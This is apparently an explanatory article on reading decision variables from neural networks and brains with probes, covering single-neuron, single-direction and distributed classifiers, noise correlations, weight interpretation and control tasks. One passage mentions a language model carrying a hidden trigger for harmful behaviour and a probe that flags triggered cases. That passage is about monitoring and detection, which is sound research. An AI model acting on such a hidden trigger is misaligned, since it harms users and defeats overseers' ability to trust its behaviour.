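# Distributed versus single-direction probes for reading decision variables in neural network agents

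## What is a decision variable, and what does a probe read?

A decision variable is a quantity inside an agent whose value determines, or helps determine, which option the agent chooses. In an animal, it might be the evidence gathered so far for "left" over "right"; in a game-playing program, it might be the expected payoff of a move. Researchers can't observe this quantity in full in a brain, and although they can inspect every number in an artificial neural network, they don't know in advance which numbers encode it. Researchers in both fields therefore estimate it with a small statistical model, which neuroscientists call a decoder and AI researchers call a probe. They must also decide whether the model should use the whole pattern of activity, one fixed combination of it, or a single unit.

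*Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (Shadlen and Kiani, 2013) defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition or a course of action, based on information and the value of the possible outcomes. Because the commitment is all or nothing but the information comes in degrees, theories of choice separate the graded quantity, called the decision variable, from the decision rule that converts it into a choice. The rule can be as simple as "go left if the decision variable is above zero".

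### The random-dot task

In the standard illustration of a decision variable, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots. Some fraction of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The experimenter controls how hard each trial is by setting that fraction, called the coherence. The monkey answers whenever it is ready by looking at one of two targets. In the version used in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, two monkeys made no errors at 51.2% coherence and came close to guessing when coherence was near zero. Their average reaction time was under half a second for the strongest motion and over a second for the weaker motion.

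One simple process, bounded accumulation, accounts for both the errors and the delays. Each moment of viewing supplies a small, noisy sample of evidence, which we can count as positive for one direction and negative for the other. The samples add up. When the running total reaches an upper bound +B or a lower bound −B, the process stops, and the sign of the bound is the choice. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* gives one small step of the process as

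dV = κ(C + C₀)dt + dW

Here V is the running total, which starts at zero; C is the coherence, whose sign gives the direction of motion; C₀ is a constant bias toward one side; κ sets how strongly the motion drives the total; and dW is random noise with a mean of zero. When C is large, the total moves quickly toward the correct bound. When C is near zero, the noise dominates, so the total takes longer to reach a bound and may well reach the wrong one.

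V is the decision variable. Because of the noise, two trials with the same coherence can end in different choices at different times, and V should explain the difference. This gives a stricter test than checking whether a signal varies with the stimulus, because a signal that only registered the motion on the screen would fail. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, required a candidate signal to predict choice and reaction time among trials with the same direction and strength of motion. They also required later samples of the signal to predict the choice better than earlier ones, and to include the information in the earlier ones, as a running total must.

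### Counterparts in artificial agents

An artificial neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number is an activation, the output of one unit, or neuron, on a given input. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes each neuron as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adding a constant, and passing the result through a fixed nonlinear function.

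The networks in that paper estimate action values, or Q values. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the Q value of an action as the total reward expected after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. The network outputs one Q value for each action, and the standard agent takes the action with the highest value. When there are two actions, the difference between their Q values is a decision variable in the full sense, because its sign determines which action the agent takes.

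Not every value a network computes is a decision variable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and outputs both a next action and an estimate of how well the game will go. The estimate is for the position as a whole, so recovering it with a probe does not by itself identify the variable that selects the move.

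Language models choose among tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If a question allows only the answers A and B, the logit of A minus the logit of B serves as V. Its sign shows which answer the model favours, and its size shows how strongly. The same measure works for agents that call software tools, because the first token of the call distinguishes the tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses it this way.

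In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a test from animal experiments to check whether the logit difference behaves like a decision variable or is only a score that happens to favour right answers. They gave models that accept images simple judgements of contrast, size and shape. A deterministic model returns the same logits every time it receives the same picture, so it lacks the trial-to-trial noise found in monkeys. As a substitute, the researchers used many pictures with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the shapes.

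In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers with a larger logit difference were more often correct even when the strength of the evidence was the same. Stronger evidence went with a larger logit difference on correct answers and a smaller one on errors (slopes of +8.08 and −1.11 in the contrast task). Bounded or noisy evidence models predict this pattern because strong evidence rarely produces a wrong answer, and when it does, noise has pushed the total only slightly to the wrong side. On complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. There is therefore good support for treating the logit difference as an accumulated-evidence signal in simple judgements, but the question is still open for harder ones. In both cases, the logit difference determines which token the model prefers.

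The logits come at the end of the computation, and most of the interest lies in what happens before. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers communicate through the residual stream. The stream is a vector at each token position, equal at a given layer to the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention modules bring in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward modules between them transform what is at each position. A choice may therefore take shape gradually, and a researcher can look for it at any layer.

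A token's logit is a weighted sum of the network's final vector, with one row of a fixed matrix as the weights, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out. The difference between two logits is therefore also a weighted sum of that vector, with the difference between the two rows as the weights. The same is true of two Q values when the last layer is linear. At the output, the network therefore computes its decision variable along a single direction, which can be found from the weights of the last layer. Earlier layers are not guaranteed to represent the variable this way.

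### How a probe is made

To build a probe for a choice, a researcher runs the agent on many cases and saves the activation vector from the same place each time. In a language model, this might be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the layers. The researcher labels each vector with the option the agent went on to choose, then trains the probe to predict the labels from the vectors, holding out some cases to test it. Training adjusts only the probe's weights and leaves the agent unchanged.

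If the target is a category, such as left or right, the fitted model is a classifier. If the target is a quantity, such as the strength of the evidence, the task is a regression. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* and explain why the model must be tested on new cases. A flexible model can learn the accidental noise in the data used to fit it, which is called overfitting. The risk is especially high with large networks. Given 4,000 neurons and 500 cases, a linear classifier can almost always find weights that fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on those cases is not evidence that it has found a real signal.

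The simplest measure of success on new cases is accuracy, the share of correct predictions. Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy achievable without the activations. With two equally common choices, the chance level is 50%. But if an agent goes left in 80% of cases, always predicting "left" gives 80% accuracy.

The AUC (area under the curve, or AUROC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, however common each choice is. In Kumaran and colleagues' contrast task, with correct answers as the positive cases, the size of the logit difference reached an AUC of 0.907, against 0.864 for the strength of the evidence in the picture. This means that in about nine in ten random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the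 larger logit difference. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many cases if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

A probe's score may carry more information than its predicted label, because it reflects how far an activation vector lies from the classifier's boundary. *Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* links this distance to the accumulation models described above, in which the evidence governs reaction time as well as choice. On that view, a probe fitted only to left and right labels may yield a graded estimate of V.

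### One neuron, one direction or the whole pattern

The rest of the comparison covers three readouts. A single-neuron readout uses only one neuron's activation. A single-direction readout projects each activation vector onto a fixed direction, which amounts to taking a weighted sum of the activations. A distributed classifier can weight every neuron, with weights fitted to the joint pattern of activations.

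A distributed probe is usually a linear classifier, so its score is a weighted sum of neuron activations and its weights define a single direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines a probe as a direction. A single neuron is also a direction, with only one non-zero weight. Contrasting "distributed" with "single-direction" probes is therefore misleading unless the classifier is nonlinear or uses several directions at once. Probes differ in how the researcher chooses the direction, how many neurons it spans, and whether one direction is enough to read the variable.

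The method used to choose a direction matters in practice. One can subtract the average activation in one condition from the average in the other, or also adjust that difference for how widely the activations scatter within each condition. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions along the whole range between these two methods in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

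Taufeeque and colleagues could read their Sokoban agent's planned moves from individual channels (a channel is one unit repeated at every square of the board) without fitting a probe.

The evidence is mixed on whether one direction is enough. In the monkeys' random-dot decisions, Steinemann and colleagues found that nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones, and that weights fitted at one moment worked nearly as well at others, which suggests a single running total. In the tool-calling experiments, the researchers moved a model's activations on one tool request toward its activations on another. The part of the shift along their chosen direction recovered some of the logit difference, far more than a random direction of the same length typically did, but the rest of the shift also had a substantial effect.

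### Decodable, used, and read by the network itself

A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations, above chance, on cases outside the fitting data. Decodability is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in which a difference between two averages identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. A probe that accurate is useful for monitoring whether or not the model relies on the direction it reads.

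But decoding a variable from a brain region's activity is weak evidence of what the region does. Glaser and colleagues point out that a powerful decoder could classify images from activity in the retina, even though that is not the retina's function. The timing of a signal is not conclusive either. The motor areas send a copy of the movement command to the brain's touch-processing areas, so signals about a movement can reach those areas before the movement starts.

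Whether the network causally uses the variable is a separate question. It does if changing the signal, with everything else held fixed, would change the choice. Researchers have three main ways to test this in an artificial network.

- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs.
- **Ablation** removes a neuron, a direction or some other feature from the activations, so that any change in behaviour shows what depended on it.
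- **Patching** replaces activations in one run with those from another, for instance a run in which the agent chose differently.

Ablation and steering can both give misleading results. Barez and colleagues note that an ablation with no effect does not prove that the network did not use the signal, since it may have used a second copy elsewhere. Steering can push the network into a state that changes the output without engaging the mechanism it normally uses.

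Even if a signal passes these tests, the probe's weights may not match the ones the network applies. The probe's weights are chosen only to predict well, and because neurons often carry overlapping information, very different sets of weights can predict about equally well. The later stages of the network use only one of these sets.

Steinemann and colleagues found that a plain average over the cells that respond to one of the choice targets, between 9% and 21% of those recorded, tracked the decision nearly as well as decoders that took weighted sums over the whole population. These cells also provide the dominant connection from the recorded area to the regions that launch the eye movement. Although the decoders found the right variable, their weights were a remarkably poor guide to which cells these were, and anyone who used the weights to infer the wiring would have picked the wrong cells.

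## How do a single neuron, a single direction and a distributed classifier differ?

A single neuron, a single direction and a distributed classifier differ mostly in how much noise they can cancel. Good decoder weights add up the signal and cancel noise, and a neuron with no signal of its own can still help cancel noise. A decoder's weights can therefore be a poor guide to which neurons carry a choice.

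### The three readouts in one formula

Suppose an agent picks one of two options, + and −, equally often, and we record the activation vector x of one layer each time. Let d be the average vector on + cases minus the average on − cases. Let S be the covariance matrix of the activations' scatter around the average for each choice. Its diagonal entries are the variances of single neurons, and its other entries measure how much each pair of neurons varies together. The standard analysis assumes that the scatter is Gaussian and S is the same for both choices.

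Much of the scatter in a brain is trial-to-trial noise. In a deterministic network, the scatter comes from other differences between the inputs, which also act as noise for a probe.

A linear readout with weights w gives each case the score wᵀx, the weighted sum of its activations. Its quality depends on the separation, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

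separation = wᵀd / √(wᵀSw)

A cut-off halfway between the averages gives an accuracy of Φ(separation/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Accuracy is 50% at a separation of 0, 69% at 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3. The AUC is Φ(separation/√2).

| Readout | Weights w | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron i | 1 on neuron i, 0 elsewhere | dᵢ / √Sᵢᵢ |
| Difference of means | d | dᵀd / √(dᵀSd) |
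| Linear discriminant | S⁻¹d | √(dᵀS⁻¹d) |

*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a network that generates particle-physics data, explains what the last two directions optimise. The difference of means is the direction along which the class averages lie farthest apart. The discriminant, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, also keeps the spread within each class small, which gives it the largest separation of any linear readout. Sadeghi and Becker add that, under the Gaussian assumptions above, no other score, linear or not, reaches a higher AUC. Logistic regression, the most common trained probe, finds the same direction if it has enough data.

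### A neuron with no signal can deserve a large weight

In a two-neuron example, neuron 1's activity is the choice (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 4, and neuron 2's activity is only the same noise. Each neuron also has its own independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The difference between the mean activities for the two choices is d = (2, 0). For a fixed choice, the covariance matrix S has 4.25 on the diagonal and 4 off it.

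Neuron 1 alone has a separation of 2/√4.25 = 0.97, which gives 69% accuracy. The difference of means, d, gives the same accuracy because neuron 2 has the same average for both choices, so d puts weight only on neuron 1. The discriminant, S⁻¹d = (4.12, −3.88), has a separation of √8.24 = 2.87, which gives 92% accuracy.

The gain comes from subtracting neuron 2, which measures the shared noise, from neuron 1. This leaves the choice plus a little private noise. Neuron 2 therefore gets a large negative weight, although on its own it predicts the choice no better than chance. Statisticians call a variable like neuron 2 a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model that also receives the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline, so it diagnoses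 the disease more accurately than a model given only the marker.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to the uninformative neuron. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two recording channels with discriminant weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The channel with the smaller weight had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, while the other had a correlation of 0.04.

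The same thing can happen across time. If a classifier receives activity from before and after a stimulus, it may weight the earlier activity heavily to subtract the baseline. A researcher who treated large weights as evidence of stimulus information would wrongly conclude that the brain had information about the stimulus before it appeared.

### Some noise averages out and some does not

If a hundred neurons each have a separation of 0.3 and independent noise of equal size, any one of them gives an accuracy of Φ(0.15), or 56%. Adding up all hundred activations multiplies the gap between the averages by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10, so the separation rises to 3 and the accuracy to 93%.

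In this case S is a multiple of the identity matrix, and S⁻¹d points the same way as d. The difference of means is already the best possible classifier, and nothing is left for a fitted one to gain. (If the noise were independent but unequal, the discriminant would do better by giving the noisier neurons less weight.)

Language models seem to fall between the two examples, often close to the second. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between logistic-regression directions and differences of means, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest cases overlapped more. The similarity in the two-neuron example above is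 0.73.

The jump from 56% to 93% depends on the noise being independent across neurons. If the noise of every pair of neurons had a correlation of just 0.05, a hundred neurons would give 73% accuracy, and adding more could never raise it above 75%. The shared noise raises or lowers all the neurons together, as a change of choice does, so any weights that cancelled the noise would also cancel the signal.

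*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the general formula for stimuli that vary continuously, and the same algebra holds for two classes. Write the covariance as S₀ + εddᵀ, where the last term is noise along the signal direction and ε is its size. If I₀ is the squared separation without that term, the squared separation with it is

I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

which can never exceed 1/ε, however large I₀ becomes. In the example, ε is 0.05/0.09, so the squared separation can't exceed 1.8.

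Correlated noise isn't always harmful. In the two-neuron example, the discriminant can remove the noise because it affects both neurons, while the choice affects only one. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* notes that correlations between neurons can raise, lower or leave unchanged the information they carry. The effect depends mainly on whether the noise correlations have the same sign as the correlations in the neurons' responses to the signal.

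*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a good reason to expect the harmful kind of correlated noise in brains. Neurons in the cortex get their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal, so averaging over more cortical neurons can't remove that noise. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, where correlated noise reduced the information about the direction of a moving pattern.

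Artificial networks have a similar limit, because a layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. A distributed classifier over thousands of neurons may therefore do only slightly better than one over a few dozen well-chosen neurons. This may partly explain why a plain average over a minority of cells did so well in the monkey experiments.

### Getting from weights back to the signal

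A classifier's weights turn activations into a score. To find which neurons carry the signal, we need to know how much each neuron's activation changes when the score changes. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and these changes an activation pattern, and they derived a simple rule for computing the pattern from the filter.

Let s = wᵀx be the score, and let C be the covariance of x over all cases, with both choices pooled. Measure x and s from their averages, and write the activations as a pattern a times the score, plus a remainder e that is uncorrelated with the score:

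x = as + e

Now take the covariance of both sides with s. The remainder drops out, which leaves Cov(x, s) = a·Var(s). Because s is wᵀx, the left side is also equal to Cw. Therefore

a = Cw / Var(s)

Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. This is often called the Haufe transformation.

For the discriminant, the result is proportional to the difference of means, d. When the two choices are equally common, C = S + ddᵀ/4, so multiplying C by the weights S⁻¹d gives a multiple of d. In the two-neuron example, this turns the weights (4.12, −3.88) into a multiple of (2, 0), so neuron 2's value becomes zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also states that the rule completely removes suppressor variables for an unpenalised discriminant.

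For a plain discriminant, the same pattern can be found by subtracting two averages for each neuron, without training a classifier. Haufe and colleagues accept that the classifier predicts better but that its weights add nothing to what this simpler analysis shows about where the signal is.

Skipping the transformation can cause large errors. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger distractor overlapped, and trained logistic-regression classifiers on them. The raw weights of the unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. After the transformation, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every version of the classifier. The raw weights also varied much more between datasets.

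Researchers now use the transformation in studies of choice. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied it to decoders of magnetic brain recordings, then compared regions using only the size of each coefficient. It ignored the sign because that could depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes were labelled.

The rule gives a misleading pattern when the score is noisy, because the pattern shows whatever varies with the score, including noise. If we use neuron 1 alone as the score in the two-neuron example, the pattern is proportional to (5.25, 4). Neuron 2 then appears to have about three quarters as much signal as neuron 1, even though it has none.

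*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) raises the separate objection that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions, so it can highlight parts of a brain image that the model ignores because their weights are fixed at zero. The pattern is evidence of where the signal is present, but it doesn't show what the probe uses, let alone what the brain or network uses.

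### Which direction to steer along

The immediate effect of steering along a direction v depends on how later stages of the network read the activations. If they read the choice through weights r, adding αv to the activations shifts the value they receive by α·rᵀv, and r cannot be determined from d or S.

In the two-neuron example, suppose that later stages read only neuron 1. A step of length 1 along the difference of means then shifts the value they read by 1, and a step of the same length along the discriminant shifts it by 0.73. If later stages instead read neuron 1 minus neuron 2, the step along the difference of means still shifts the value by 1, but the step along the discriminant shifts it by 1.41. The discriminant can therefore have the larger effect. But stepping along it also lowers neuron 2, which doesn't happen when the choice changes naturally, so any other part of the network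 that relies on neuron 2 gets a false value.

This is the main argument for steering along the difference of means, and it has some experimental support. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures with known features added, such as a printed timestamp. They compared the activations for the same picture with and without the feature to obtain a true direction to test against. In every convolutional layer of one network, on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier's weights separated the pictures better.

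The estimate of d improves further when the cases come in matched pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels everything they share, such as the prompt's topic.

### Penalties and sparse probes

The formula S⁻¹d breaks down when there are more neurons than cases, because the estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty, also called ridge, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Haufe and colleagues show that it turns the discriminant into

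w = (S + λI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, this is the ordinary discriminant. As λ grows, the λI term swamps S and the direction approaches d. The accuracy in the two-neuron example falls from 92% at λ = 0 to 90% at λ = 1, 74% at λ = 10 and finally 69%, the figure for the difference of means.

Those figures assume that we know S exactly. When we estimate S from few cases, a moderate penalty often improves accuracy on new cases by reducing overfitting.

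Sadeghi and Becker varied a single penalty in this way to produce the range of directions they compared. They caution that a trained logistic probe may lie outside this range. If there are more neurons than cases and the classes are perfectly separable, shrinking the probe's penalty moves it towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the nearest members of the two classes.

An L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero. Haufe and colleagues warn against treating the neurons with nonzero weights as the ones that carry the variable, because a sparse set of weights can extract a signal that is present in many channels. Dense weights can also extract a signal from a single channel. In their simulation, the L1 weights had a correlation of 0.65 with the true pattern, compared with 0.76 for L2.

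A k-sparse probe sets the number of neurons directly, by allowing at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1 it is a single-neuron readout. The difficulty is in choosing the neurons, since a layer of 4,000 has more than ten billion possible sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe five ways to choose:

- Rank the neurons by the absolute difference between their class averages and keep the top k.
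- Rank them by mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class.
- Train a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty and keep the k largest weights.
- Train a series of probes, keeping only the neurons with the largest weights each time, until k are left. This is called adaptive thresholding.
- Search for the best set with an optimisation algorithm that can prove no better set exists, which is practical only for small k.

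Each method was followed by training a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons. To save computation, the last two methods were run only on the neurons with the largest mean differences.

The method matters if there are suppressors. Neuron 2 in our example has no mean difference and no mutual information with the choice, so the first two methods would rank it last. In a large layer they would miss the pair that reaches 92%, and a filter on mean differences could discard neuron 2 before the search began. Excluding neuron 2 is a drawback if the goal is accuracy, but an advantage if the goal is to find the neurons that carry the signal.

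Sparse probes also make more sense in the hidden layer of a feed-forward module than in the residual stream. In the hidden layer, each neuron passes separately through a nonlinear function, which makes a variable more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect a variable there to line up with single coordinates. Even in the hidden layers, a network may represent more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and it involves single neurons responding to several unrelated features. Their experiments on language models found neurons like this, as well as some that seemed to respond to only one feature.

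### When one direction is not enough

All the readouts so far rely on the choice shifting the average activation in some direction. The exclusive-or rule is the simplest case where it doesn't. Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the agent goes right if the two values match and left if they differ.

Each neuron then averages zero on both kinds of case, so the difference of means and the discriminant are both (0, 0). Every direction has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A linear probe with a well-placed cut-off can still classify three of the four combinations correctly, which gives 75% accuracy, but no linear probe can classify all four correctly.

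The product of the two neurons' activations is +1 for right and −1 for left, so it predicts every choice. To read the variable, we need both directions, which span a two-dimensional subspace, and a nonlinear rule for combining them. Fitting a linear classifier inside that subspace doesn't help, because it again selects only one direction.

A subspace can also be necessary when there are more than two options. The average activations for K options span at most K − 1 dimensions, so three moves may need two directions even if the readout is linear. Distributed alignment search instead chooses a subspace by the effect of intervening on it.

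Nonlinear probes can use many more quantities than linear probes. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* notes that N neurons have on the order of N² pairwise products and N³ triple products. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about eight million pairwise products. A probe that can use them all may find an exclusive-or variable, but it may also find many variables that the network never computes.

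### What a flexible probe can learn by itself

Suppose the two neurons in the exclusive-or case register two features of the input, and the network combines them ten layers later or never. A nonlinear probe would still predict the match perfectly, because the probe would do the combining. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

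"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to test whether a probe reads information from a representation or learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

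A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have reached nearly all its accuracy by memorising, which the real-task results alone wouldn't reveal. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, didn't help consistently.

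Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well on accuracy because each word's identity is easier to read there.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of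 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give each word a random but fixed label, test only memorization, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but its other tests pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalizes complicated probes.

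Selectivity measures how much of a probe's success could come from the probe's flexibility, not how much information the neurons carry. In the exclusive-or example, there are only four activation vectors, so a nonlinear probe can fit any labelling of them and scores 100% on both the choice and the control. Its selectivity is zero, although the two neurons completely determine the choice. Low selectivity therefore does not establish whether the network computes the variable.

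### Why linear readouts work at all

Linear probes work more often than one might expect, given how nonlinear deep networks are. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes linear structure necessary. Information passes between parts of a transformer through linear maps, namely the fixed matrices that attention modules apply to the information they move and the matrix that produces the logits. A later stage that reads a feature through weights w gets the value wᵀh, where h is the activation vector. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The feature is therefore represented along the same direction in every context.

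The proof is valid but establishes less than the title suggests, because it assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. It then shows that if all contexts share a readout, they must use a common code. It doesn't show that any particular decision variable is read this way. Saurez and colleagues say that their account may not cover features that control where attention goes, which work through a nonlinear step, and that it doesn't settle when a feature takes up one direction or several.

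To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so a linear probe could still read some of the information. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure known from earlier work on this kind of arithmetic, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs.

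This result shows that a network with a nonlinear output layer does not always develop linear structure. But the successful runs did develop it, so something besides a linear output layer must also favour it. Jiang and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued that training a model by gradient descent to predict the next token tends to produce linear representations. The two explanations are compatible, and Saurez and colleagues present theirs as a complement to the earlier one.

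*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats the encoding of a sentence as a sum of parts, each binding an item to a role, such as a noun to the role of subject. Linear probes can then recover which item fills which role, and the paper builds working probes directly from this structure.

None of these accounts implies that a decision variable will be linear at the layer where a researcher looks for it. A transformer's feed-forward modules begin with a linear map but then apply a nonlinear function, so a module can read two directions separately and combine them by exclusive-or. The two directions would then jointly determine the choice, even though every linear score at that layer had an AUC of 0.5.

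## What have recordings shown about how brains carry choices?

Neuroscientists have found single neurons that track the evidence for a choice about as accurately as the animal does, but very few that predict the choice well on their own. Readouts that combine many neurons predict it much better. These readouts can still recover a single number, even when the neurons behave very differently from one another.

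### Neurons as accurate as the monkey

The early evidence came from recordings in area MT during the random-dot task. Most neurons in this region of visual cortex respond more to motion in one direction, called the neuron's preferred direction, than in the opposite one. In *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) recorded from these neurons while monkeys judged the motion, and compared how well the neurons and the monkeys told the two directions apart. Most neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkeys.

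Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, reported the full comparison between neurons and behaviour, using 216 neurons in three monkeys. A typical neuron could account for both the weakest motion the monkey could reliably judge and how the monkey's accuracy rose as the motion grew stronger. Earlier studies of vision had mostly found that neurons were much less sensitive than the animal, but many of them compared measurements made at different times, under different conditions and often in different species. The researchers also matched the size, speed and direction of the dot pattern to each neuron they recorded, which favoured the neuron in the comparison.

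The result is surprising because a monkey that averaged over many such neurons should do much better than any one of them. The researchers thought the monkey might rely either on a few neurons with independent noise or on a much larger pool with correlated noise, which averaging can't remove.

### Choice probability

In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues tested whether these neurons' activity varied with the choice and not only with the motion. They compared trials that had the same motion but ended in different choices. Their measure, choice probability, is the probability that a neuron fired more on a random trial that ended in a choice of its preferred direction than on a random trial that ended in the opposite choice. This is the AUC of a single-neuron readout of the choice with the stimulus held constant.

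Across 299 neurons in four monkeys, the average choice probability was about 0.55. The neurons fired about 7% more on trials where the monkey chose their preferred direction. Under the Gaussian formulas above, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a separation of 0.18, so guessing the choice from one such neuron would be right about 54% of the time. Between 25% and 29% of the neurons, depending on the direction of motion, had a choice probability significantly different from chance. Of the significant values, 84% were above 0.5.

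Several controls tied the difference in firing to the monkey's judgement. The difference persisted when exactly the same dot pattern appeared on every trial, so accidental differences between patterns did not cause it. It disappeared when the dots lay outside the part of the visual field that the neuron responds to, and it shrank when the monkey judged motion along an axis about which the neuron carried little information. It appeared within about 50 ms of the start of the response and then stayed constant. Britten and colleagues took this timing as evidence that the neurons contribute to the decision, since a signal sent back from the decision should grow as the decision forms.

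In two of the monkeys, the more sensitive neurons had clearly higher choice probabilities, but in the other two, sensitivity and choice probability were not significantly related. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* also reports inconsistent choice signals, in two monkeys that judged textures.

A simple model helps to explain what a choice probability of 0.55 means. Suppose the brain adds up a pool of neurons with Gaussian noise and chooses according to whether the total is above or below a cut-off, and suppose the stimulus favours neither side. If ρ is the correlation between one neuron's activity and the total, then

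choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2)

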